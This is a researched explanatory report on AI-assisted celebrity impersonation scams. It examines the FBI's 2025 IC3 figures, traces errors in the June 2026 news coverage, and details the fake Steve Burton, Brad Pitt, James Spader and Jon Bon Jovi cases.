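# Celebrity impersonation scams in the June 2026 coverage of AI fraud

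## What did the June 2026 reports say, and what had the FBI counted?

In a celebrity impersonation scam, a criminal poses as a famous person, or as that person's manager, to get money from a fan. There are two main forms. In a relationship scam, which is a type of romance scam, the supposed star writes privately to one fan, builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, and eventually claims to need money. In a fake endorsement, the star seems to recommend an investment or a product, often in a social media video that can reach anyone scrolling past, and people who believe it send their money to the seller.

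Neither form depends on artificial intelligence. A criminal can copy photographs from an actor's public page and type every message by hand. AI supplies pictures, sound and conversation that the actor had no part in. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of it.

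The loss figures in the June 2026 coverage come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, which the FBI set up in May 2000 to collect reports of online crime from the public. Anyone can file a complaint through its website. The FBI says IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and give them a crime type and an adjusted loss. In 2025 IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. A complaint is the complainant's own account of what happened, which matters in cases involving AI because a victim often doesn't know how the criminal made the video.

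### How the story travelled

The FBI released the report on 6 April 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. An FBI brochure on ic3.gov lists the year's ten costliest crime types, gives the same totals, rounded, and directs readers to the site's annual reports page for the full report.

The FBI's annual report had a section on AI for the first time. In the press release, published by HSToday as *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI listed scammers' materials, including voice clones and "believable videos depicting public figures or loved ones". "Public figures" could cover a senator as easily as a film star. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported the headline numbers, 22,364 complaints and $893 million, a day after the release. The figure that several outlets ran as news in June had therefore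 been public for two months.

An article in the Wall Street Journal seems to have revived it. The Journal spoke to Michael Machtinger, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, and to Jake Braun, who runs the Cyber Policy Initiative at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. Their remarks predate June. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *FBI’s 2025 Internet Crime Report*, linked to the Journal in a blog post; one reader grumbled about the paywall on 27 May, and another quoted Braun on 29 May. Braun's point was that AI companies like to call today's AI the worst anyone will ever use, and that by the same logic the count of AI complaints will never again be as low as it is now. (He may well be right. But 2025 is the first year with a count, so there is no trend yet to test him against.)

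The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026) introduced a fake celebrity into the coverage. A Malaysian news app dates the article 1:15 a.m. on 7 June local time, which was early evening on 6 June in London. That is consistent with Sohail (2026), *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*, a rewrite of the article published on the technology site Wccftech on 6 June. The Independent repeated Machtinger's and Braun's remarks from the Journal, with credit, and told several victims' stories. A San Francisco mother paid a $5,400 ransom for a daughter who had not been kidnapped. A 93-year-old woman in Ohio lost $1.5 million to a fake FBI official. A Californian woman named Abigail sent $81,000 to a man she believed was the soap actor Steve Burton.

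Malwarebytes, a security software company, published *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026) on 8 June. It gave the loss to the dollar, repeated Machtinger's remark and mentioned romance scams in general, but did not mention film stars or individual victims. On 16 June, the website UNILAD Tech reported that some people had lost their life savings to criminals posing as "Hollywood stars". Among the earlier June pieces, only the Independent's described anyone who had paid a fake star, so Abigail is the obvious candidate for one of these victims. This is a guess, because UNILAD Tech gave no details of any case. Burton is also known for daytime television rather than Hollywood films.

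Some details changed as outlets repeated the story. The Independent called the FBI's document the first report of its kind, but only the AI section was new. It quoted Machtinger as saying that AI-made messages "can look very official and very legitimate to even the most trained individuals". Sohail presented the remark as being about voice impersonation. Malwarebytes put the Independent's introductory words inside the quotation marks, as if Machtinger had said them, which suggests that its writer worked from the Independent rather than the Journal.

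Those slips are fairly harmless, but mixing totals is a more serious error. In an article about AI scams, the Independent reported 31,000 complaints from people under 20 and more than 32,000 about government impersonation. Both figures cover all such complaints to IC3, with or without AI. Of the government impersonation complaints, 260 mention AI. The FBI gives no AI count for all under-20s, but it counts 355 AI complaints from people aged 17 or younger. Similarly, in the Ohio case, an Independent photo caption attributed the $1.5 million to deepfakes and voice cloning, but the article's account of the woman's story described a fake official, a warning about her assets and a trip to cryptocurrency machines, with no mention of AI.

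### Was there an FBI warning in June?

UNILAD Tech also referred to an FBI public service announcement, which is IC3's name for its dated notices about particular frauds. The FBI lists the 2025 announcements at the back of its annual report. Several touch on AI or impersonation, including one from 3 July 2025 on fraudulent investment clubs, but none of the titles mentions celebrities.

A June 2026 notice on the subject is hard to find. On 20 July 2026 the FBI issued an announcement about criminals who pose as IC3 staff, which pointed readers to four earlier notices on similar scams. They concern imitations of the IC3 website, impersonators of police and officials, criminals' use of generative AI, and an infographic on deepfakes that the FBI produced with the American Bankers Association's foundation. Nothing identifies any of them as being from June 2026. This is weak evidence that no June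 notice exists, because a list of related reading is selective, and there may be one on a related topic.

More likely, the June stories were not based on a separate warning. Outlets could draw on the AI section of the April report, the April press release's advice to "Take a Beat" before handing over money or personal details, and Machtinger's comments to the Journal, in which he urged victims to report. The Independent and Malwarebytes added advice from the FBI and financial institutions to verify a caller through an official contact, distrust urgent demands for payment, and tell the bank quickly. The advice is sensible but not specific to scams that impersonate film stars.

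### Inside the $893 million

The Independent described the money as stolen in scams that "incorporated AI". The FBI's definition is looser. IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related", in addition to recording its crime type, when "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The 22,364 complaints therefore include any that mentioned AI, whether or not anyone established that a criminal used it. They made up 2.2% of all complaints in 2025 and 4.3% of all losses.

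The phrase "Americans lost" is also an approximation. IC3 received complaints from more than 200 countries in 2025, and those complaints accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the year's losses. The FBI does not break down the AI figure by country.

The table below lists the crime types most relevant here, with averages calculated from the FBI's figures. In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a firm's email, or otherwise pose as its staff or suppliers, to divert payments.

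| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 |
| Confidence/Romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
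| All 26 crime types, added up | 13,496 | $798.6 million | $59,200 |
| FBI's headline total | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $39,900 |

Investment fraud accounted for fewer than a fifth of the complaints but 71% of the money lost. Confidence/Romance, the category that would include a fan who thought she was an actor's girlfriend, accounted for about 2% of the nearly $900 million total. June reports that gave this total and then described people losing their savings to fake Hollywood stars could easily have misled readers about how much of the money was lost to such scams.

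The $19.0 million covers more than romance scams. The FBI defines the category by the victim's belief in a relationship that may be "family, friendly, or romantic", and it includes the grandparent scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and can use voice cloning to sound like them. The FBI puts losses to these calls at over $5 million in 2025, but does not make clear whether that sum covers only calls in which victims suspected AI. If it does, and if it is part of the $19.0 million, about $14 million remains for all feigned friendships and romances, whether or not the scammer impersonated a celebrity.

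IC3 received 23,159 Confidence/Romance complaints in all, with losses of $929.3 million, or about $40,100 each. The average loss was about $30,400 in the 626 complaints that mention AI and about $40,400 in the rest. Victims who mention AI therefore appear to have lost about a quarter less on average.

The lower average loss in complaints that mention AI doesn't show that AI makes romance scams less lucrative. A ransom call is over in an afternoon and may bring in a few thousand dollars, as one did in San Francisco, while a fake courtship can drain an account for a year. Distress calls like that one probably make up a larger share of the AI complaints than of the rest, given the news coverage of voice cloning, and that alone would lower the average. A few very large losses can also change an average over 626 complaints considerably. In investment fraud, the average loss was higher in complaints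 that mentioned AI ($145,100) than in those that didn't ($116,800), but that comparison deserves no more weight.

### The missing rows

The rows in the FBI's AI tables fall short of its headline totals by 8,868 complaints (40%) and $94.8 million (11%). Double counting cannot explain the gap, because it would make the rows add up to more than the totals, and the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type.

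In the FBI's tables for all complaints, the rows by crime type also fall short of the total, adding up to 768,452 out of 1,008,597. Analysts assign crime types "as appropriate", so many complaints probably never receive one of the 26 published types. But under a rule in the FBI's appendix, a descriptor such as "AI Related" is available only after someone has selected a crime type, so every AI-related complaint should fall under one of the rows.

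The FBI also gives two different sets of figures for the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency, which should match. The AI section gives 7,623 complaints and $658.7 million, while the cryptocurrency section gives 8,712 complaints and $741.6 million. It looks as if the FBI built its AI breakdown from a smaller set of complaints than its headline total, and as if most of the missing $94.8 million, about $83 million, involved cryptocurrency. The FBI doesn't explain the difference.

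The gap matters less for celebrity impersonation than its size suggests. Even if all the missing money belonged under Confidence/Romance, which is very unlikely, that category would total about $114 million, under 13% of the headline figure.

### Why fake celebrities have no count

Counting the complaints that mention AI is a poor way to measure its use, and the result can be too high or too low. The victims most thoroughly fooled by a deepfake have the least reason to mention one. AI-written text is even harder to spot, because a chatbot's messages read much like those of a fluent stranger. Fraud also often goes unreported, so IC3's totals probably capture only a fraction of it, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people.

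The FBI argues that AI's role in investment fraud is under-reported. Of more than $8 billion in investment fraud losses, $632 million had a reported link to AI, and the FBI takes this as proof that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it is bad, because the same gap would appear if victims had noticed every use of AI and most investment fraudsters had not used it.

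Over-counting gets less attention. Under the FBI's definition, a complaint about a worthless investment in an "AI trading robot" would count even if the fraudsters had not used AI. So would a complaint from someone who later decided that a real clip from an old interview was a deepfake. No one knows how many of the 4,356 investment complaints are of this kind.

IC3 has no category for celebrity impersonation. Government impersonation is the only one of its 26 crime types defined by whom the criminal pretends to be, though tech support comes close, and none of the three descriptors identifies scams that use a famous name. In the AI section, the FBI mentions celebrities once, under investment scams, where it describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of "celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures" to sell fraudulent opportunities. Under Confidence/Romance, it describes fake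 profiles, chatbot scripts and AI clones of relatives, but doesn't mention actors or singers. Going by these descriptions, fake endorsements are the only form of celebrity scam known to be included in the $893 million. They fall under investment scams, the largest category in that total, but the amount lost to them is unknown.

Relationship scams with a fake star are probably scattered across several complaint types. A fan who sent an "actor" money for his divorce would most naturally fall under Confidence/Romance. One who paid a "manager" for a meeting that never took place might fall under advance-fee fraud, meaning payment for a promised benefit that never arrives. The FBI notes that cryptocurrency investment scams often begin on social media or dating apps, so a fan whose "famous boyfriend" talked her into using a false trading platform could be counted under investment. Since each complaint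 gets a single type, the statistics would then not show the romance. The $19.0 million could therefore be less than fake stars took with the help of AI. It could also be more, because IC3's published tables don't show whether any of those 626 complaints involved a celebrity.

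## What happened to the woman who thought she was in love with Steve Burton?

The woman The Independent called only Abigail is Abigail Ruvalcaba. She was 66 when ABC7, a Los Angeles television station, broadcast her story on 26 August 2025, more than nine months before the June 2026 articles. The station's written account, *Woman conned out of life savings by scammers using AI* (Ozebek, 2025), includes messages between her and the scammer and the loss figure from a police report. KTLA's *California woman loses home after being scammed by AI deepfake* (2025) followed a day after the broadcast and includes an interview with her. Knutsson's *LA woman scammed out of $81K and condo by fake celebrity impersonator* is a write-up of a longer podcast interview with her daughter, Vivian Ruvalcaba, which was out by early February 2026.

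Almost all the other coverage retells these three. They agree on the main events, but much of the detail, especially about the sale of Abigail's home, comes from Vivian's account. The buyers dispute part of that account.

### From Messenger to WhatsApp

Steve Burton has played Jason Morgan on the American soap opera *General Hospital* since 1991. Someone using his name messaged Abigail, a regular viewer, on Facebook. The date of that first message is uncertain. KTLA put it "over a year" before the August 2025 interview, while Ozebek reported that the videos began arriving on Facebook Messenger in October 2024. Both could be right if the typed messages came before the videos.

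The scammer (nobody knows if there was more than one) then got her to open an account on WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging app. There "Burton" told her he wanted to spend the rest of his life with her, and that "Steve Burton and Abigail Burton" sounded "like a dream come true". Abigail told nobody, not even her husband. Vivian believes the scammer groomed her to keep the secret.

He also told her that he had lost properties in the Los Angeles fires, which gave a well-paid actor a believable reason to be short of money. The fires broke out in January 2025, about three months after the first videos, so this story can't explain anything she sent in 2024. Vivian says her mother believed it because she has bipolar I disorder, a psychiatric condition with episodes of mania, in which mood and energy are abnormally high and judgement is often impaired.

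"The beach house is something we will love, baby," the scammer wrote to Abigail, who thought she was helping to pay for a home they would share. Early in 2025 she reminded him that he had once suggested selling the condo in Harbor City, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, where she lived with her husband. "I said no. Now I don't care," she wrote. He replied that he supported her if selling would give them "a fresh start".

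Vivian told Knutsson that the scammer "was pressing her to sell". The exchange is milder than that but consistent with her account. He had already planted the idea, so he only had to be supportive when Abigail came round to it. Vivian told KTLA that the sale took less than three weeks.

Vivian found out in February 2025. A request for a $500 gift card had first alarmed her, but when she asked questions, her mother, Abigail, told her it was none of her business. Abigail showed her a video of the man she thought was Burton only after Vivian threatened to go to the police. Vivian contacted the police the same day she realised what was happening. They assigned an investigator who, she said, already knew about such scams and "how little they can help". Good Morning America's *How a fake video of 'General Hospital' star scammed a woman* (2025) reported that the authorities were still investigating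 that August. None of the coverage names a suspect or mentions an arrest.

### The video

Vivian managed to save one of the videos. In it, a man who looks just like Burton says, "Hello, Abigail. I love you so much, darling," and says he had to make the video to make her happy. He greets her by name, so someone must have made or altered the video for her rather than reused an old interview clip.

ABC7 showed the video to AI experts, who agreed that it was likely made with software that had cloned Burton's voice and image. Ozebek doesn't name the experts or explain how they reached that view, so the published evidence supports only "likely." *Steve Burton, AI-Generated Imposter, Scams Woman Out of Life Savings* (2025), an article on the soap opera news site Michael Fairman TV, omits that qualifier and says the experts agreed that AI was behind the video.

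ABC7 also played the video for Burton outside the studios where he films the show. "Sounds like my voice for sure, 100%," he said. The station invited viewers on social media to guess which clip was fake.

Vivian described a clip in which the man called her mother "Abigail, my queen". It may be another part of the saved video or a different video. She told Knutsson that it wasn't grainy and that "to the naked eye, you couldn't tell", but also that she knew right away it was AI. Perhaps she knew more from the situation, a television star declaring his love to her mother, than from any flaw in the picture.

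Abigail didn't accept that the video was AI. Vivian told KTLA that her response was, "No, how are you telling me this is AI if it sounds like him?" Abigail argued that it was his face and his voice, and that she watched him on television all the time. Her years of watching him made her surer that the man was real, because she was comparing the video with a face and voice she knew well. She also thought their phone calls proved he was real, though it is unclear from the accounts who spoke on those calls or whether the voice was a clone.

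By August 2025 she knew that she had been in what she called "a fantasy world", but she said of the video, "To me, it looks real, even now."

Some later versions made the technology sound more advanced. PYX 106's *Woman Lost Her Home And Life Savings In Celebrity AI Deepfake Video* (2026), a short item on a radio station's website, credited the scammers with "convincing video calls". The three first-hand accounts describe video messages and ordinary phone calls, but no live video. A live video call is harder to fake than a recorded message because the fake face has to respond on the spot, and the scammer can't redo it until it looks right. This case is not evidence that anyone faked one.

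### What she sent and what she nearly sent

According to a Los Angeles Police Department incident report, Abigail sent the scammer at least $81,304 in gift cards, cash and bitcoin. She and Vivian have also mentioned cheques, money orders and Zelle, a service for sending money between American bank accounts.

Vivian described her mother pulling out a sandwich bag of about 110 gift cards, worth between $25 and $500 each. The cards were worth at most about $55,000, so if the bag held all of them, Abigail sent at least $26,000 in other ways. She had bought the cards on credit, so the headlines about lost "life savings" are only partly right. In August 2025, Vivian said her mother was "in complete debt" and would have to file for bankruptcy.

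| Amount | What it was | Did the scammer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least $81,304 | Payments listed in the police report | Yes |
| $350,000 | Sale price of the condo | No sign of it in the first-hand reports |
| $70,000 | Planned payment out of the sale money | No, Vivian stopped it |
| About $200,000 | Gap between the sale price and the condo's value, by Vivian's estimate | No, the buyers gained from the low price |

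Vivian says similar homes were worth about $550,000 at the time. If her estimate is right, the biggest loss came from selling the home for too little. The scammer's pressure led to the sale, but a property company, not the scammer, benefited from the low price.

The first-hand accounts differ on whether Abigail owned the condo outright. Knutsson called it "paid-off", but Vivian wrote on her GoFundMe page, which KTLA cited, that $45,000 remained on the mortgage. The page is the better source, since Vivian wrote it herself while trying to get the home back. Repaying that mortgage would have left about $305,000 before selling costs.

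It is unclear what happened to the rest. Vivian said the $70,000 was to come from money that was "sitting there". On these figures, well over $200,000 should have remained after the transfer, but Knutsson wrote that "nearly everything would have been gone" if it had gone through. Abigail may have had debts to pay, or the dispute over the sale may have tied up the money.

### How $81,304 became $431,000

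Several articles reported that Abigail gave the scammer the money from the condo. The mistake probably began with a loosely worded sentence in KTLA's report, which said that she "agreed to sell" the condo and "send the proceeds to the scammer". She may well have agreed to that, but it doesn't mean she sent the money. TV Insider's *‘General Hospital’ Star Steve Burton’s Likeness Used to Scam Woman* (2025), which drew on KTLA's interview, reported the agreement as a completed payment. So did the entertainment site Suggest and Particle.news' *AI Impersonator of Steve Burton Bilks Fan, Triggers $350,000 Condo Sale*.

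Particle.news also reported that the scammer took the $81,000 in roughly three weeks, apparently confusing the period over which she made the payments with the time it took to sell the condo.

The error also reached a reference work. *Incident 1194* (2025), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, recorded that Abigail had reportedly transferred the sale proceeds. It also recorded that her daughter stepped in before a further $70,000 was sent.

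Other outlets gave totals that included money Abigail never sent. eWeek's *AI Deepfake Scam Featuring Soap Opera Star Drained Woman of $431,000* (2025) evidently added the full $350,000 sale price to the $81,000 in payments, although the same article described her as only preparing to send $70,000 of the sale money. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonating Soap Star Causes Woman to Lose Life Savings* (2025), a page from the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that puts the payments at "over $150,000". One headline on that page gives $151,000, which is the $81,000 plus the $70,000 that Vivian stopped.

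The largest figure comes from Adaptive Security, a company that sells protection against this kind of fraud. Its *Scammer Uses Deepfake Video of Actor to Steal Woman's Home & $630k* claimed that Abigail had transferred more than $630,000. The company gave no breakdown, but $81,304 plus the condo's estimated market value of $550,000 comes to $631,304. If the claim is based on that sum, it includes $200,000 that nobody paid.

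The first-hand reporting supports the police figure. Vivian told both ABC7 and Knutsson that she stopped the $70,000 payment, and Atlanta Black Star (2025) reports this correctly. She also wrote that she had begged the buyers to reverse the sale and offered to return their money, an offer that would make little sense if the scammer already had it. The police said "at least", so the true loss could be somewhat higher, but nothing in these accounts suggests it was hundreds of thousands of dollars higher.

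By these standards, The Independent did well in June 2026. It kept the $81,000 separate from the condo, which it said Abigail had sold for $200,000 less than its estimated value. But it left out her illness, the lawsuit and the dates. A reader could easily have assumed that the case was counted in the FBI's figure of nearly $900 million for 2025, but it may not be. At least some of the messages, and perhaps many of the payments, date from 2024. Vivian went to the police, but none of the accounts mentions a complaint to IC3.

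### The fight over the condo

Vivian says the buyer was a wholesale property company that asked very few questions. Such companies typically buy homes cheaply and quickly and pass them on at a profit. Abigail's husband was living in the condo but did not sign the sale documents. The reports don't make clear whether he was a co-owner, which could affect whether she was free to sell without him. Abigail was also hiding the sale from him, and in one message she warned the buyer not to park in the driveway because her husband could see it on a doorbell camera.

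After discovering the scam, Vivian contacted everyone involved in the sale. She sent them her power of attorney for her mother and three letters from her mother's doctors. The letters, she wrote, confirmed that Abigail "lacked the capacity to make these decisions". The buyers told her they would call back. Instead, her parents found a notice taped to their door giving them three days to pay or leave. The company had reportedly sold the condo by late August 2025. Vivian said the new owner offered to sell it back for $100,000 more than it had paid, but the family didn't have the money.

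Ozebek reported on 27 August 2025 that Abigail and Vivian had filed a lawsuit to reverse the sale, but KTLA reported the same day that they were still planning to sue. Their attorney argues that Abigail cannot tell fact from fiction and so lacked the mental capacity to enter into a contract such as a home sale. The buyers' attorney "strongly disagrees" and says the evidence is clearly on the buyers' side.

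Vivian wrote on the fundraising page, as quoted by Suggest, that doctors diagnosed her mother, Abigail, with bipolar disorder at 27, that Abigail lives on permanent disability benefits, and that she was in a manic phase when the scammer targeted her. The legal dispute depends on whether Abigail understood the sale when she agreed to it. Her diagnosis alone doesn't settle that, because people with bipolar disorder sign valid contracts all the time. The doctors' letters could be strong evidence, but they are not public, and neither is any evidence the buyers have.

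The message about the doorbell camera could help either side. Vivian sees it as a warning the buyers ignored. The buyers could answer that a woman who planned around her husband's camera knew she was selling her home, and both may be true. Abigail seems to have understood that she was selling the condo while being completely wrong about why, and the court may have to decide whether that is enough to undo the contract. The resale also complicates the case, because the new owner may have bought the condo without knowing any of this.

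In August 2025 the family hoped their attorney could stop an eviction due on 3 September, but it seems to have been only delayed. Knutsson reported that Abigail and her husband were out by March and "fully evicted and locked out" by October. The October date fits the earlier reports, but the March date is hard to reconcile with KTLA's report in late August that the couple still faced eviction. March may have been when the buyers first tried to remove them. By early 2026 Abigail was living with relatives in another state, and her husband, in his mid-70s, was still working because they had been counting on the condo for their retirement.

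Vivian had trouble finding a lawyer. One told her that a case could cost more than $150,000. Another, she says, failed to act even after she explained her mother's illness. An eviction attorney testified in court that Vivian had never mentioned the romance scam, which Vivian strongly disputes. The lawyer who eventually took the case is working on contingency, so the family pays only if it recovers something.

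Vivian now thinks power of attorney "may not be enough" and recommends conservatorship, in which a court gives someone else control over a person's affairs. A power of attorney lets a relative sign on someone's behalf but doesn't normally take away that person's right to sign, so Abigail could still sell the condo without her daughter knowing.

No outlet had reported a ruling or settlement by early December 2026. Bureau of AI's *Scammer used AI deepfakes of 'General Hospital' star Steve Burton*, an entry added to an online register on 19 November 2026, still described the lawsuit as filed and disputed. That is weak evidence that the case remains open, because the entry relies on a single Times of India article from three days earlier and its facts match ABC7's August 2025 report. The register even lists the case as "first reported" in November 2026.

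### What Burton says about the other fans

Burton was not surprised when ABC7 told him about Abigail. When the station asked how many women he knew of who had been duped by scammers using his name, he said, "That I know of who have lost money, it's in the hundreds." This is his own rough count, and he didn't say what period it covers or how many of the scams involved AI. He said victims come to his public appearances and look at him as if they have had an online relationship with him for a couple of years, and he has to tell them he doesn't know who they are.

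Burton has also seen some of the scams begin with impostors replying to fans who comment on his verified Instagram account. The impostors lure the fans to other pages, where they eventually ask for money. "I would never ask for money," he said. In a Facebook warning that Suggest quoted, he told fans that if he messages them at all, he does so only from his Instagram account, and that his agent or anyone else representing him would never contact them.

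His wife, Michelle Lundstrom, gave fans a simpler rule in April 2026. Michael Fairman TV's *Steve Burton’s Wife, Michelle Lundstrom, Raises Alarm on AI Scammers and Hoaxes* (2026) quoted her as saying he was "not privately messaging anyone". This advice is safer because a fan who believes Burton sometimes sends private messages still has to work out whether a particular account is his. Lundstrom added that he doesn't use WhatsApp and has no management team or fan cards, both of which scammers use to get money from women. Another fan had allegedly lost $40,000 in a supposed relationship with him. Lundstrom had hoped Good Morning America's report on the scam would improve things, "but sadly it has not".

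## What do other cases of fake stars have in common with it?

Three other women have described their dealings with a fake star in enough detail to compare their cases with Abigail's. A woman in France lost €830,000 to a "Brad Pitt", one in Massachusetts lost nearly $100,000 to a "James Spader", and one in Louisiana lost more than $10,000 to a "Jon Bon Jovi". The faked material ranged from a single photograph to videos made on request, but the impostors told very similar stories.

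### Anne and the fake Brad Pitt

Most outlets give the Frenchwoman's name only as Anne. She was an interior designer, 53 when she went public, and was married to a wealthy businessman when the scam began. In February 2023 she joined Instagram while on holiday in Tignes, a ski resort in the Alps, and an account in the name of Jane Etta Pitt, Brad Pitt's mother, contacted her. Someone posing as Pitt then wrote, "My mother told me a lot about you", according to TheCable's account of her television interview. The introduction explained why Pitt would write to an interior designer he had never met.

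Her first payment was for something minor. "Pitt" said he had bought her presents and needed money to get them through customs, according to the American radio station WHEB (2025). He asked her to marry him, and she divorced her husband. *French woman in her 50s loses €830,000 to 'fake' Brad Pitt* (Kim, 2026), drawing on the French broadcaster BFM TV, reported that "Pitt" asked for money for hospital treatment after learning that she had received a large divorce settlement.

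Gulf News' *French woman faces cyberbullying after falling for fake Brad Pitt* said the fake Pitt's treatment was for his kidneys, and that his bank accounts were supposedly frozen because of his divorce from Angelina Jolie. WHEB said he claimed to have cancer. Both versions fit a story about kidney cancer, and the references on Anne's bank transfers mention a kidney transplant. The real Pitt was going through a long divorce from Jolie, so Anne would have found that part of the story was true if she had looked it up.

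The scammers also sent pictures. One showed "Pitt" holding a sign that read "I love you Anne", according to Irish Legal News' *And finally… money Pitt*. Others showed him in a hospital bed. WHEB also mentions videos, but says the couple communicated only by text, so there was apparently no live call.

Marwan Ouarab, an investigator who took up Anne's case, told Mark Seal of the online magazine Air Mail that she suspected something all along, but that the scammers had "the right words" every time and "really understood Anne's psychological profile". *Who Ya Gonna Call?* (Wells, 2026) summarised Seal's article for the website Longreads.

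The scam ended in the summer of 2024, when Anne saw a photograph of the real Pitt with his girlfriend, Ines de Ramon. By then it had lasted about a year and a half, as Nation News' *AI Brad Pitt dupes French woman out of €830,000* also reports.

Outlets report nearly the same sum, €830,000, or about $850,000 at the time. Their agreement is weak evidence by itself, because the early reports all seem to have taken the figure from Anne's interview. Her later claim against her banks is better support, since a bank can check particular transfers against its own records.

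The French channel TF1 broadcast the interview on *Sept à huit* on 12 January 2025. So many people ridiculed Anne online that TF1 withdrew it and confirmed the removal on 14 January, according to The Connexion's *French TV show pulled for mocking woman who fell in love*. That headline is slightly wrong, because the public mocked her, not the programme. Isle of Wight Radio's *French woman faces online mockery after being conned out of £700,000* quoted the presenter, Harry Roselmack, on the "wave of harassment against the witness".

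Anne told a French YouTube show that she was not "crazy or a moron" and had come forward "because I am not the only one". Four months earlier, Fortune's *Fake Brad Pitt swindles €352,000 from two Spanish victims* (2024) had reported five arrests in Spain over a scam in which two other people also paid a fake Brad Pitt.

By February 2026 she was preparing to sue several banks. Kim reported her argument that they should have questioned transfers with references such as "William Bradley Pitt kidney transplant". Bidard's *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks*, evidently written a little later, reported that she had sued two of them over 18 payments. If those 18 cover the whole loss, they averaged about €46,000 each.

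According to a police source in Daily Tribune's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025), police in Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean where Anne had filed a complaint, were trying to locate the accounts that received her money. Ouarab apparently found the scammers within 48 hours, but according to Wells no charges had followed and Anne was still trying to get her money back. Wells's summary dates from August 2026 and Seal's article from April 2025, so it is unclear how current that is. Bidard reported in 2026 only that an investigation was under way.

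### Linda C. and one photograph of James Spader

Linda C., a 66-year-old in Massachusetts who wanted some excitement in her life, enjoyed watching James Spader in the crime series *The Blacklist*. She therefore wrote to what looked like his Instagram account, and "Spader" wrote back. AARP's *A Celebrity Friends You and Asks for Money. Don’t Do It*, which tells her story, withholds her surname to protect her from criminals who target people known to have paid.

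Linda noticed warning signs at first in their emails, but she believed the scammer after he sent her a picture of Spader in jeans and a golf shirt. The picture didn't prove his identity, because anyone can send a picture of a famous actor. Perhaps the casual clothes made it look like a private snapshot rather than a publicity photograph.

Over the next year the conversation moved to texts and phone calls, and the requests grew. One was for a $10,000 "loan" towards a holiday they would take together. To explain why a television star needed a loan, the scammer said the star's management team controlled his money. Linda packed for the trip and waited for him to take her to the airport. "That's how real I thought this was," she told AARP.

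She lost nearly $100,000. AARP doesn't say how she paid, when this happened or what convinced her that the man wasn't Spader. The scammer is probably overseas, and there is no sign that anyone has identified him.

AARP's account leaves unclear how the scammer passed as Spader on the phone. Linda took calls from "Spader" for months, even though she knew the actor's voice from *The Blacklist*, as Abigail knew Burton's from *General Hospital*. The scammer may have cloned the voice, done a passable impression, or had an excuse for sounding different.

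A celebrity scam can also work without friendship or romance. AARP's *Think Blake Shelton or Kevin Costner Is Really Messaging You?* describes a case from "a few years ago" in which J.R., a woman in her 60s in Alabama, heard that she could enter a $1 million contest to become the country singer Blake Shelton's fan of the year. She wired $17,500 in three payments to enter. There was no contest, and the "manager" she dealt with did not work for Shelton. Hers was a fairly ordinary advance-fee fraud that used a famous name.

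### Leslie Pickett and the fake Jon Bon Jovi

Leslie Pickett's case became public in October 2026 through *Super Scam Me*, a National Geographic documentary by investigative journalist Mariana van Zeller. Pickett, who lives in Louisiana, had idolised Jon Bon Jovi since she was 14. She was 55 by the time of the documentary, according to *Ez a nő 1 évig azt hitte, Jon Bon Jovival randizik*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus that drew partly on her interview with Business Insider.

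An unverified Instagram account with Bon Jovi's photograph sent Pickett a message. The conversation moved to the messaging apps WhatsApp and Telegram, and the scammer sent her flowers and videos. Pickett could tell "Bon Jovi" what to do and within minutes receive a personalised video of him doing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake Jon Bon Jovi Used AI Videos to Scam Woman* (2026). They also had a video call, which lasted a few seconds. The picture was poor, but Pickett said the man on the screen really did look like the singer.

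IBTimes UK reported that the scammer spent seven months building trust before he asked for money. The scam lasted about ten months, so Pickett probably made all her payments in the last three. She paid through PayPal, the American payment app Cash App and bitcoin, and the charges included fees for a supposed meeting and a security check. She became suspicious when promised meetings kept falling through, and asked van Zeller for help.

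An ethical hacker, someone who breaks into systems for legitimate purposes, then set a trap with a fake bitcoin transaction and obtained the scammer's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The address led to Lagos, Nigeria. IBTimes UK's headline fairly describes the romance as "traced to Nigeria", but an IP address gives only a connection's rough location, and people can disguise theirs. It also doesn't identify the person using the connection, and PCWPlus mentions no arrest. In the documentary, Van Zeller set out to confront a different scammer face to face, one who had approached her posing as a four-star general.

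Pickett lost a little over $10,000, far less than the other two women, but she says it put her so deep in debt that she faced foreclosure. National Geographic's press release *Emmy Award-Winning Journalist Mariana Van Zeller Goes Undercover* (2026) and ABC7's *National Geographic's new documentary 'Super Scam Me'* (2026) also mention the foreclosure threat. They hardly count as separate confirmation, because Disney owns both companies and ABC7's wording closely follows the press release. The headline of TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’* suggests she kept the home. It also rounds the ten months up to a year.

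### The cases side by side

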